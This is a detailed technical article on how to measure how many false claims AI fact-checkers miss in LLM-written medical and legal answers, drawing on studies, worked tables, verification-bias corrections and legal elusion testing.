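Doctors and lawyers sign whole documents. If each of a document's n claims has the same chance of being false, independently of the others, and the reviewer corrects every flagged error, then

chance of at least one false claim = 1 − (1 − q(1 − r))ⁿ.

When q is 5%, a document of 20 claims has a 64% chance of containing a false claim before checking. The checker with 50% recall lowers this to 40%. The table also includes documents of 7 and 36 claims. Seven is the median for the answers in Vladika and colleagues' study, and 36 is roughly the average for the discharge summaries that Zeba and colleagues tested.

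| Claims in the document | No checker | 50% recall | 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30% | 16% | 3% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% | 10% |
| 36 | 84% | 60% | 17% |

Halving the number of errors reduces the number of faulty documents by less than half, because many documents start with two or more errors and still have at least one left. Recall would have to be about 95% to reduce the risk of an error remaining in a 20-claim document to 5%.

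The difference is smaller when errors are rare. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reviewers found hallucinations in 41 of 356 AI-drafted visit notes, or 11.5%. If those notes had 20 claims each and the errors were independent, about 0.6% of the claims would be false. A checker with 50% recall would then nearly halve the share of affected notes, to about 6%.

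However, errors are probably not independent. If the 1,000 claims in the running example came from 50 documents of 20 claims each, the 50 false claims might be scattered at random, or 10 of the documents might contain five each. The checker's misses might also cluster, so that it finds all the errors in some documents and none in others.

| Pattern, with 50% recall and no false alarms | Documents with a false claim before checking | Still with one afterwards | Of these, documents without any flag |
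|---|---|---|---|
| Errors scattered at random | 32 | 20 | 12 |
| Errors in fives, each with an even chance of a flag | 10 | 9.7 | 0.3 |
| Errors in fives, checker finds all five or none | 10 | 5 | 5 |

If each faulty document contains five errors and the checker has an independent 50% chance of catching each one, it corrects about half the errors but leaves almost as many faulty documents as before. However, nearly every faulty document gets at least one flag, so a reader who rechecks every flagged document in full would find almost all the errors. Rechecking doesn't work if the checker catches either all five errors in a document or none, because five documents then go out with five errors each and no flag.

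Some evidence suggests that errors cluster. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, asked three AI tools about news and legal documents on the proposed US ban of TikTok. Of 40 answers, 12 contained hallucinations, and those 12 averaged between 1.5 and 4 hallucinations each, depending on the tool. The sample is small, and one author did all the annotation. In cardiology, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* reports 59 distinct errors in answers to 39 of 160 questions. If the errors had been scattered at random, they would have affected about 49 questions, so the clustering is mild.

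An early mistake may lead a model to make others. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) tested this by replacing an early wrong fact with the correct one and letting the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, so the drop can't be attributed to the correction itself.

Less is known about whether a checker's misses cluster. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLMs tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. An LLM that checks another LLM's writing may share a misconception that caused several errors in that writing, and would then be likely to miss all of them.

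### A check-and-rewrite system for cancer care

Vladika and colleagues evaluated their cancer checker's verdicts and its effect on whole answers. In the main runs, a November 2024 version of GPT-4o wrote the answers from retrieved guideline passages and did all the checking and rewriting. Retrieving new passages for each claim worked better than reusing the answer's original passages. The whole process used about ten times as many tokens as writing the answer alone.

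The researchers tested it on four sets of questions. They wrote two from guidelines on prostate and breast cancer and took a third, on neurology, from an earlier study. The fourth consisted of 40 anonymized real cases from a hospital tumor board, a meeting where specialists decide on treatment.

| Question set | Questions | Claims | Precision | Recall | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
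| Validation, prostate cancer | 50 | 428 | 66% | 78% | 20% | 8% |
| Test, prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 404 | 100% | 47% | 10% | 0% |
| Tumor board | 40 | 519 | 85% | 46% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 65 | 474 | 86% | 52% | 7.7% | 3% |

Human raters decided which verdicts were right. A medically trained scientist, supervised by a physician, rated the validation and tumor board sets. On the test set, four physicians independently rated each item, and a fifth broke ties. All four agreed in 85% of cases. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which Vladika and colleagues attribute to how rarely the checker was wrong. Such statistics do come out low when nearly every item gets the same rating, but having so few false claims also leaves little evidence of how well the physicians agreed on them.

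Recall was highest, at 78%, on the validation set, but the researchers had also used that set to choose their prompts, favoring recall over precision. Recall on the other three sets was between 46% and 52%, which is a better guide to how the system would do on new questions.

The residual error rate on the validation set was about 2%. For the tumor board cases, the published precision, recall and specificity (99%) imply that about 11% of claims were false before checking and about 6% of those that passed were false. Because the published scores are rounded, the residual rate could be from about 3% to 10%. The same method doesn't work for the test set, which had no false alarms. Precision is then 100% however many claims are false, so the share of false claims can't be calculated from it. The residual rate would be 2.7% if 5% of the claims were false and 5.6% if 10% were.

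The system had its lowest recall on the tumor board cases but also improved the most answers there, because there was more to fix. Vladika and colleagues explain that the other questions could usually be answered directly from a guideline passage, whereas real cases had no ready-made answer. On the test set, the system flagged nothing in 53 of the 60 answers and left them unchanged. On the tumor board set, it flagged something in 80% of the 40 answers and improved half of them. That improvement rate doesn't show how many errors were left, and the estimate above implies that the system missed roughly 30 false claims in those 40 answers.

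The paper's abstract reports "up to a 50% overall answer improvement and an 80% hallucination detection rate". These two figures come from different models and different questions. The 50% is GPT-4o's result on the tumor board cases, where it detected only 25% of the hallucinations. The 80% is MedGemma 27B's result on the validation set. GPT-4o detected 50% on that set, which is also the figure Vladika and colleagues gave in the abstract of their December 2025 preprint. The raters also counted other kinds of error, and the 25% is based on only a handful of hallucinations. The overall recall of 46% is more useful to someone deciding whether to use the system on real patients' cases.

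The researchers compared six freely downloadable models, including MedGemma, with GPT-4o on the validation set. Each model wrote its own answers and then checked them. The residual error rates below are approximate because they come from the paper's rounded counts.

| Model | Claims false before checking | Precision | Recall | Residual error rate | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
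| OpenBioLLM 70B (medical) | 21% | 88% | 33% | 15% | 4% | 10% |
| Llama 3 70B | 20% | 83% | 61% | 9% | 8% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 14% | 80% | 56% | 7% | 18% | 16% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 13% | 79% | 83% | 2% | 30% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Medical 32B | 15% | 72% | 55% | 8% | 24% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13% | 68% | 46% | 8% | 20% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 66% | 78% | 2% | 20% | 8% |

OpenBioLLM had the highest precision, so a buyer who chose by precision would pick it, but it also had the lowest recall and left the most errors. About one in seven of the claims it passed was false, and it made more answers worse than it improved. GPT-4o had the lowest precision, but only about one in 45 of the claims it passed was false.

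Some of this contrast arises because OpenBioLLM's answers had far more errors to begin with. A higher error prevalence raises the residual error rate, and it also raises precision because more of the flags land on false claims. If OpenBioLLM had checked answers with an error prevalence of 8%, like GPT-4o's, its recall and precision would imply a residual rate of about 5.5%, still more than twice GPT-4o's.

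Precision falls when false claims are rarer. With GPT-4o's recall of 78% and specificity of 96%, precision would be about 63% if 8% of claims were false, but only 28% if 2% were. The residual error rate would also fall, from about 2% to 0.5%, so the checked text would be safer despite the lower precision. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools that detect invented references in academic papers, gives a more extreme example. If 2% of references were invented, a rate it describes as realistic for a publication venue, only about 16% of the best independent tool's flags would be right. Combining a precision figure from one study with an error prevalence from another is therefore a mistake. Recall and specificity usually carry over better, although they too can change with the kind of text.

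Vladika and colleagues also tried their fact-checking method on AMEGA, a benchmark that grades answers to 135 questions about 20 patient cases against medical guidelines. The method raised the scores of all 16 models they tested. GPT-4o's score rose from 25.4 to 26.5, but it reached 28.3 with self-refine, a simpler method in which the model criticizes and revises its own answer. The two methods did about equally well for the recent Gemini models, and fact checking was clearly better for two smaller open models. AMEGA scores depend on meeting set criteria, so these gains are only indirect evidence that fewer false claims remain.

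### Results with newer models

GPT-4o is now an old model, but studies of newer ones have not consistently found higher recall. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, the closest successor to Vladika and colleagues' work, GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked the claims against four European guidelines. The researchers ran the experiment three times with each of four ways of retrieving evidence, and reviewed all 606 claims that the checker flagged on its first pass. Only 44.7% to 50.6% of the flags were correct, depending on the retrieval method. Recall in a single run was 35.6% to 41.2%, counting only errors that at least one run had flagged.

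The study also measured the residual error rate directly, which few others do. A physician who did not see the checker's verdicts reviewed 100 claims it had accepted and found five wrong. The sample deliberately included a larger share of doubtful claims, and weighting the results to correct for this gives an estimated error rate of 3.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. All five errors were small departures from the guideline, such as a heart rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170.

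If the 3.2% rate holds for all 14,274 accepted claims, the checker missed about 450 errors, compared with the 284 it correctly flagged. That implies a recall of about 39%, close to the figure measured in single runs, and an error prevalence of about 5%, as in the running example. The match may be partly luck, because the confidence interval for recall runs from 23% to 75%. Even so, this checker's precision was about half that of Vladika and colleagues' system on the tumor board cases, and there is no sign that it let more errors through.

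Results for GPT-5.4 as a checker are mixed. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) tested several models on long medical answers and found that GPT-5.4 had much lower recall than Mistral Small 3, the smallest model tested. Letting GPT-5.4 reason for longer did not help. More reasoning did help in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a legal test of whether the model notices when the cited page of a court opinion does not support the statement attached to it. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 caught 59.8% of the mismatches and wrongly flagged 13.1% of the correct citations. If 5% of citations were wrong, only about 19% of its flags would be right, and 2.4% of the citations it passed would be wrong. The checker in the running example has a precision of 100% and a residual error rate of 2.6%, so the claims it passes would be about as reliable as the citations GPT-5.4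 passes.

### Why accurate flags do not vouch for the rest

A checker with 100% precision invites this argument:

1. Every claim that the checker flags is false.
2. The checker did not flag this claim.
3. Therefore, this claim is true.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because line 1 is about flagged claims and this claim wasn't flagged. Logicians call this mistake denying the antecedent. The missing premise is that the checker flags every false claim, meaning its recall is 100%. With that premise, the conclusion follows from line 2 alone, so the argument doesn't need the perfect precision assumed in line 1.

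Real checkers don't have perfect recall, but a weaker version of the premise still supports a weaker conclusion. It is easiest to see with odds:

odds that a passed claim is false = odds before checking × (1 − recall) / specificity.

In the running example, the odds that a claim is false are 1 to 19 before checking. Recall is 50% and specificity is 100%, so a pass halves those odds to 1 to 38, or the 2.56% given earlier. Checking raises the share of true claims from 95% to more than 97%, so most of the user's confidence in a passed claim should come from the share that was true before checking.

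The mistake is easy to make because users who follow up every flag learn how often flags are right, but they don't find out about missed errors unless those come to light in some other way. High precision is also not a reliable sign of high recall. In Liu and colleagues' legal test, Claude Code had the highest precision of all the agents but lower recall than three others.

The same problem comes up when an LLM checks a mathematical proof for flaws. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on AI agents in economic theory, cautions that "a verifier that fails to break a claim does not certify it". If the model that wrote the proof and the model that checks it are prone to the same mistake, repeated checks can all miss the flaw.

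Readers can make the reverse mistake with checkers that approve claims. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested a strict program that certifies numbers in AI-written papers when it can trace them to a source. The program certified only about a third of the traceable numbers. A reader who took "not certified" to mean "not supported" would have been wrong in most cases.

Some designers look for errors among the claims that would otherwise pass. *VERGE* (2026) describes a system that reads clinical notes for signs of colorectal cancer in younger adults. If its LLM reports that a symptom is absent, the system searches the note for text that suggests the opposite before accepting the report. This is better than assuming a symptom is absent because the LLM didn't find it, but the search uses the same list of terms as the original extraction, so both steps could miss a symptom that the doctor described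 in other words.

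## Locating where in the system errors are missed

Recall shows how many false claims a checker misses, but not where it loses them. The invented medical answer at the start contained the false claim that patients usually receive trastuzumab for five years after surgery. A checker could lose that claim in at least five ways:

- Extraction skips it, or leaves it joined to the correct statement about heart function.
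- A filter that looks for statements worth checking rejects it.
- Retrieval returns guideline passages about side effects, but not the one about the length of treatment.
- The model finds no clear answer in the passages and abstains.
- The model gives a verdict, but misreads the passage and marks the claim as supported.

An error-flagging checker gives no warning in any of these cases. It flags the claim only if every stage works, so its overall recall is a product:

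recall = extracted × selected × source found × verdict given × verdict right.

Each factor is the share of false claims that get through a stage, out of those that reached it. In this made-up example, every stage looks good.

| Stage | Success rate | False claims left, out of 1,000 | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 95% | 950 | 50 |
| Filter | 96% | 912 | 38 |
| Retrieval | 90% | 821 | 91 |
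| Model gives a verdict | 90% | 739 | 82 |
| Verdict is right | 90% | 665 | 74 |

The checker misses a third of the false claims. Even a perfect model in the last two stages would raise recall to only 82%, because the earlier stages lose 179 claims.

Multiplying the recall rates of stages tested separately can give the wrong overall recall. The product is too low when the same claims are hard for several stages. If people extracted the test claims by hand, the estimate is too high because it doesn't account for claims the system would fail to extract.

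### Losses in extraction and filtering

How many claims extraction misses depends heavily on the kind of text. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two reviewers compared 410 extracted claims with their 15 source answers, which were biographies and texts on science and geography. They found only three claims missing.

Medical advice is harder to split into claims because it is full of conditions, instructions and reassurance. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia et al., 2025) compared several claim extractors on 300 answers that an LLM had expanded from doctors' replies on Reddit. VeriScore, an extractor designed for general text, found no claims in 14.7% of them. On a second set, written by members of the public on Yahoo, it found none in 53.7%, compared with 10.1% for the paper's own extractor. Some of the Yahoo answers contained nothing to check.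 But an answer with no extracted claims gets no flags, so it looks the same as an answer without errors.

Extracting more claims doesn't necessarily help. Min and colleagues' method found claims in every answer, but when Huang and colleagues examined three answers by hand, only 14 of the 75 claims it had extracted from them were valid. Some left out a condition, such as a claim that doctors might recommend a specialist, when the original sentence limited this to rare or uncommon tests. Checking that claim doesn't establish whether the original sentence is true. Splitting too little is also risky. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when a statement with several parts wasn't split, the checker tended to call it supported even if the evidence supported only some of the parts.

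Some checkers skip a category of claims on purpose. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, 100 of the 160 questions describe a patient. The checker automatically labels claims about that patient "unverifiable" and lets them pass, since a guideline cannot confirm them. This prevents many false alarms, but if an answer misstated the patient's age or test results, the checker would miss the error.

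### CLAIMGATE, stage by stage

*CLAIMGATE* (Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues, 2026) measured several of these stages in one system. CLAIMGATE listens to a conversation and labels each legal or medical claim Supported, Contradicted or Not covered. It runs on a single desktop computer, so the audio of a traffic stop or a doctor's appointment never leaves the machine.

A small classifier, the gate, discards speech that contains no checkable claim. The program then retrieves five sections of official text. A language model restates the claim, quotes the deciding words of one rule and judges whether the two match. Ordinary code turns that judgment into a label. If the model picks no rule, the label is "Not covered".

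For traffic stops, the sources are Florida and Texas statutes and 22 summaries of federal court decisions. The gate passed 112 of 117 test claims, or 95.7%. Retrieval found a deciding rule for 105 of the 125 claims that had one, or 84%. The paper's counts imply the following verdicts on 141 claims.

| | Labeled Supported | Labeled Contradicted | Labeled Not covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
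| Rules support the claim | 58 | 1 | 7 | 66 |
| Rules contradict the claim | 4 | 39 | 16 | 59 |
| Rules do not settle the claim | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

Precision is 39/40 (97.5%) and recall is 39/59 (66%) when contradicted claims are the positive class. These figures appear to exclude claims the gate rejects. If the gate rejects contradicted claims as often as other claims, overall recall is about 63%.

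Retrieval failures cause only some of the missed errors. When Forcha and colleagues made sure the right rule was always among the five rules the system received, recall rose to just 75%, so the system still missed about 15 of the 59 contradicted claims. Some of its mistakes are simple. It labeled "the speed limit in a Texas alley is 30" as Supported while quoting a rule that sets the limit at 15. It also accepted a driver's claim that police cannot arrest someone over a seatbelt ticket, citing a court decision that holds the opposite.

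The high precision is partly a design choice. Most of the other versions tested caught more contradicted claims but also confused true and false more often.

| Version | Contradicted claims caught, out of 59 | Supported and contradicted claims confused |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 39 | 5 |
| Right rule always supplied | 44 | 7 |
| Ten rules retrieved instead of five | 46 | 10 |
| Model gives the verdict directly | 45 | 13 |
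| Model with twice as many parameters | 52 | 13 |
| No retrieval, model relies on memory | 44 | 20 |

When the model gave the verdict directly, it labelled ten supported claims as contradicted, mostly because it misread words such as "can't" and "only". Its precision was therefore at most 45/55, or 82%. Forcha and colleagues prefer the cautious version for drivers and patients, since a wrong verdict could escalate a traffic stop or affect someone's care. They think the opposite choice might be reasonable for a training tool.

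The system was also tested on 148 claims about allergies, using drug labels and guidance from US health agencies. Without retuning, the verdict step was right 87.8% of the time, and it again confused supported and contradicted claims five times. In four of those five cases, the model quoted the wrong sentence from the right passage.

The gate, which was trained on traffic talk, did not transfer as well and passed only 57% of the allergy claims. If it passed true and false claims at the same rate, the whole system could have caught at most 57% of the false ones, even if every verdict was correct. A simpler test of whether a statement resembles anything in the sources passed 146 of the 148 claims, but it also passed 10 of 25 remarks that came from a doctor's visit and made no medical claim.

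Forcha and colleagues wrote the test claims themselves, and they warn that the claims are cleaner than real speech and may overlook the same cases as the system's design. No clinician has reviewed the allergy labels. The model is also small, with 7 billion parameters compressed to fit on a consumer graphics card, so the results are weak evidence of how well the best current models would read the same rules.

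The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the recall of 66% runs from about 53% to 77%. Because 42% of the test claims were contradicted, precision would be lower in ordinary use. If the rules contradicted 5% of claims and supported the rest, the same error rates would give a precision of about 70%.

### How the score treats abstentions

CLAIMGATE returned "Not covered" for 16 of the 59 contradicted claims, and its recall depends on how one counts those answers. Recall is 39/59 (66%) if they count as misses and 39/43 (91%) if they are excluded. If they count as safe outcomes, the system handled 55 of the 59 claims (93%) acceptably.

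Whether fact checking with search looks better or worse than checking from memory can depend on whether unassessed claims count as misses. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, had GPT-4o write news stories from prompts with false details. They extracted the claims by hand and asked GPT-4o to check them, first from memory and then with web search results. Of the 532 false claims, it recognized 206 as false from memory, accepted 29 as true and gave no assessment of 297. With search, it recognized 381, accepted 68 and gave no assessment of 83.

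| Checker | Abstentions count as misses | Abstentions left out | Abstentions count as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIMGATE | 66% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o from memory | 39% | 88% | 95% |
| GPT-4o with search | 72% | 85% | 87% |

Search nearly doubles recall under the first way of counting and lowers it under the other two. GPT-4o gave a verdict on many more claims with search results, but some of the extra verdicts were wrong.

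The right way to count abstentions depends on what the product does with them. In the cardiology study, an "unverifiable" claim stays in the answer, so an abstention on a false claim is a missed error. If the product instead holds the claim until a person reviews it, the abstention is safe but takes time. CLAIMGATE would send 39 of its 141 claims to a reviewer, including 7 that the rules support and 16 that they do not settle. Leaving abstentions out of the count is the least useful option for someone who wants to know how many errors remain, because a checker can then improve its score just by abstaining on difficult claims.

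### Gaps in the sources

A better verdict step cannot help if the sources do not contain the answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, built a checker called FAITH that uses a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relationships between them. FAITH scores each claim by the shortest path between its two concepts in the graph and the meaning of the links along it. Twenty clinicians graded a sample of answers, and FAITH's scores agreed with their grades better than the other automated methods tested did.

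The graph has 3.4 million concepts and more than 23 million relationships, but it is incomplete. If FAITH cannot match a concept, it labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the answer's score. A false claim about a drug missing from the graph therefore doesn't lower the score. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest combining several graphs.

Published recall can also fail to reflect a gap in the sources. CLAIMGATE answered "Not covered" for all 16 claims that its rules do not settle, and the test counts each of these answers as correct. Its sources exclude local ordinances, so a false claim about a city's parking rules would also get a "Not covered" that counts as correct. The claim would be left out of the recall calculation, but a driver who believed it would still have the rule wrong.

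Gaps in the checker's collection also cause false alarms. Of the 606 flags in the cardiology study, 50 were on claims that a source outside the collection showed to be correct, and another 37 were on claims that followed a different version of the guideline. Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they checked the same Reddit-based answers against two sources. The doctors' original replies supported 93% of the claims, while a large collection of medical literature supported 63%. The checker wrongly rejected true claims mainly for lack of relevant passages.

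Even when the sources contain the answer, finding it depends on the retrieval method. In the cardiology study, only 31 of the 59 distinct errors were flagged under all four retrieval methods. Three runs of the whole experiment together flagged 71% to 80% of the 59, about twice as many as a single run. However, each run seems to have started from a newly written answer, so some of those errors may not have been present in every run.

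### Mistakes that writer and checker share

A model that checks its own writing, as GPT-4o did for Vladika and colleagues, may accept its own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in six small open models that answered questions about medical images. When the models judged their own answers, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones, so their recall for errors was 29%. Every model then judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how easy each error was to accept, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own.

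Hiding the original answer did not solve the problem. When the models answered the question afresh, they repeated the same error, or one compatible with it, in 79% of cases. In a more specific test, the model first worked out which visible detail would distinguish its answer from a rival one, then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. This reduced the share of wrong answers accepted to about 40%, but the model also rejected roughly 38% of the correct ones.

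Studies with text also find that models are too lenient when checking their own answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on problems in logic, mathematics and general knowledge. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from their own family (related models, such as different sizes of Llama), but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Results improved most when models checked answers from a different family.

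That suggests buying a checker from a different developer than the writer, but the benefit may be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

joint acceptance = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, both accept 4% when their errors are independent and 9.8% when the correlation is 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%. Halving one model's acceptance rate instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.3%.

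Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 open models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under another method of reading the models' judgments, joint acceptance rose slightly. The models judged fixed claims that none of them had written, so the study could not detect a model's preference for its own work. Using a checker from a different family may well help more where that preference is strong, but the checker's accuracy is still the more important criterion for a buyer.

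Asking many models doesn't remove shared mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without access to sources. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

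Access to a source probably helps more than extra votes. In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 wrote the answers from memory and later reviewed the disputed claims with the retrieved guideline passages. It rejected 234 of the 284 instances that people had confirmed as errors. The smaller checking model had already flagged all 284, so they may have been easier to spot. Still, the result shows that a model can often recognize its own mistakes when given the evidence.

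### What the text leaves out

Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks what to take for a headache. The answer says that ibuprofen relieves headaches, that adults can buy it without a prescription, and that taking it with food may prevent an upset stomach. A checker could confirm all three claims, but the answer leaves out that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding.

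Claim-by-claim checking starts from the statements in the text, so if the text leaves out a warning, the checker never retrieves evidence about it or gives a verdict on it. The confusion matrix doesn't count the omission either, although it can harm a patient as much as a false statement. Huang and colleagues say in their ethics statement that the method cannot measure omitted information, and they leave the problem to future work.

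Rewriting can create omissions. In the cardiology study, the checker flagged 18 distinct claims that were correct according to an outside source. In 11 cases, the system weakened the claim until the checker no longer flagged it, so the result was safe but the reader lost correct information.

To find omissions, a checker has to start from a list of what the text should contain and look for each item. Manrique and colleagues did this for 350 of their legal questions. An LLM split an expert's reference answer into separate ideas and marked the essential ones, then checked which of them each model's answer covered. A new brief or clinical note has no reference answer. A patient's record could supply the list for a hospital summary, but a good summary leaves out most of the record, so someone still has to decide which facts the summary needs.

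## Checking how the missed errors were counted

Measuring precision takes fairly little work, because someone only has to review the claims that the checker flagged, of which there are 25 in the running example. Measuring recall also requires counting the missed errors, which are scattered among the 975 claims that passed. Few research teams can pay experts to read every claim a checker passes, so most use a shortcut, and some shortcuts make recall look much better than it is.

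### Verification bias

If reviewers check only the 25 flagged claims in the running example and confirm that all of them are false, the checker's recall appears to be 100%, because it found every false claim the reviewers know of.

Suppose they also check 39 of the 975 passed claims, picked at random. One passed claim in 39 is false, so they would expect to find one missed error. Pooling these claims with the flagged ones would give a recall of 25/26, or 96%. That is too high because they checked every flagged claim but only one in 25 of the passed claims. The missed error represents about 25 and should be counted as 25, which gives the true recall of 25/50, or 50%.

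Medicine calls this verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It scales each group up to its full size before calculating recall:

recall = F / (F + M),

where F is the number of flags multiplied by the share of reviewed flags that were right, and M is the number of passed claims multiplied by the share of reviewed passed claims that were false.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which a scan for cancer looks abnormal in 100 of 500 patients. Of these 100, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the biopsied patients, the scan's sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%. Applying these biopsy results to all 500 patients gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal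 scans and 50 among the normal ones, which lowers the sensitivity to 57%. Specificity is too low when calculated from the biopsied patients alone, at 58% instead of 91%.

The problem was common even in leading journals. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies of medical tests.

This bias does not affect precision or the residual error rate, because each is calculated from only one of the two groups. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* makes the same point about predictive values, provided that the decision to verify a case depends only on the test result. If reviewers choose to check passed claims because they look odd, the residual error rate will be biased too.

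A milder form of the bias arises when researchers pool the errors that several checkers or people have found and treat the pool as complete. The cardiology study's single-run recall is an example. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) measured how much a checker's recall gains from helping to build the pool. One run of GPT-5 helped find errors in chatbot answers to medical questions, and that run had a recall of 71% on the resulting pool. Nine new runs with the same model and prompt had a median recall of 67%. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had not helped build the pool, had a median of 59%, though some of that gap may be a real difference between the models.

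### Sampling the claims that passed

To estimate how many errors a checker missed, experts can check a random sample of the claims it passed, preferably without knowing its verdicts. If a fraction e of the passed claims are wrong, the chance that n sampled claims contain no error is (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is 0.5% and n is 600, that chance is about 5%. So if experts find no errors in 600 claims, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.5% of the passed claims are wrong.

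If a sample of n claims contains no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is approximately 3/n, which is 3% for 100 claims and 1% for 300. A single error in the 600 claims would raise the bound from 0.5% to about 0.8%.

These figures hold only if the sampled claims are independent. Errors can cluster within documents, so 600 claims from 600 documents are better evidence than 600 from 30. The bound also requires the experts to notice every error in the sample. If they noticed only one in five, finding no errors in 600 claims would show only that the rate was below 2.5%.

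A very low error rate among passed claims doesn't guarantee good recall. Suppose a checker examines 100,000 claims and correctly flags 400 as false, and a sample of 600 passed claims turns up no errors. The 99,600 passed claims could still contain almost 500 errors, which would make recall about 45%.

Lawyers face this problem with elusion tests, in which they sample the documents that a search left behind. They have had reason to worry since Blair and Maron's study of legal search in the 1980s. The results can be hard to interpret, as in the more recent patent case *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*. Deal Genius had searched its email for documents that O2COOL wanted. This left 590,706 documents that did not match the search terms or that its reviewers had rejected. Deal Genius checked a random sample of 2,397 of these and found two relevant documents, an elusion rate of 0.08%.

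The pile had since grown to 662,502 documents, however, and the court's special master estimated that about 530 relevant ones remained (Favro, 2023, *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*). Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 70 to 2,000. Deal Genius had produced 54 documents after its latest search, so that search may well have missed many more than it found. Favro gives 2% as an example of a threshold that parties might agree on, which here would have allowed more than 13,000 missed documents.

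An additional search term then found 28 more documents, all of them relevant and none of them in the sample. This led Favro to doubt the elusion test and order Deal Genius to review another 50 documents. The order seems sensible, but the 28 documents are weak evidence that anything was wrong with the sample. The sample covered only 0.4% of the pile, and a random sample of that size would miss all 28 about nine times out of ten.

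The reviewers' decisions also need sampling. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from an association of e-discovery specialists, warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall. It recommends also sampling the documents that people reviewed, including those they rejected. For a fact checker, a second expert would look at some of the flags that the first reviewer dismissed as false alarms.

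### How many errors a recall figure rests on

The uncertainty of a recall estimate depends on the number of false claims in the test, which may be very small even if the test has thousands of claims. A checker that finds 7 of 15 errors has a recall of 47%, the figure that Vladika and colleagues reported for their test set. With 15 errors, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 25% to 70%, so the checker might miss three quarters of all errors or less than a third.

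| Errors found | Recall | 95% confidence interval | Claims to review if 5% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 15 | 47% | 25% to 70% | 300 |
| 28 of 60 | 47% | 35% to 59% | 1,200 |
| 70 of 150 | 47% | 39% to 55% | 3,000 |
| 280 of 600 | 47% | 43% to 51% | 12,000 |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many errors, and therefore about four times as much expert time.

Correcting for verification bias increases the uncertainty, because each missed error found in the sample represents many in the full set. In the running example, the reviewers found one error among their 39 passed claims, which gave a corrected recall estimate of 50%. Two errors would have given 33%, and none would have given 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a real study of 435 women in which a test for cervical cancer had a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but one missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

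Some publications leave out the confidence interval. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested an LLM that judges whether references support medical claims in *MedProbeBench*. On 200 pairs of claims and references, they report a precision of 87.3% and a recall of 85.6%, measured against the majority vote of three experts. The interval for recall would be about 77% to 91% if half the pairs were in the positive class, and far wider if only 20 were.

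### Wrong and disputed labels

All these calculations assume the experts' labels are correct. When false claims are rare, even a few wrong labels can distort the scores badly. Suppose the experts label the 1,000 claims correctly, except that they mark 2% of the 950 true ones as false. The reference set then contains 69 claims labeled false, 19 of which are true. A perfect checker would flag the 50 real errors and pass the other 19, so its measured recall would be 72%.

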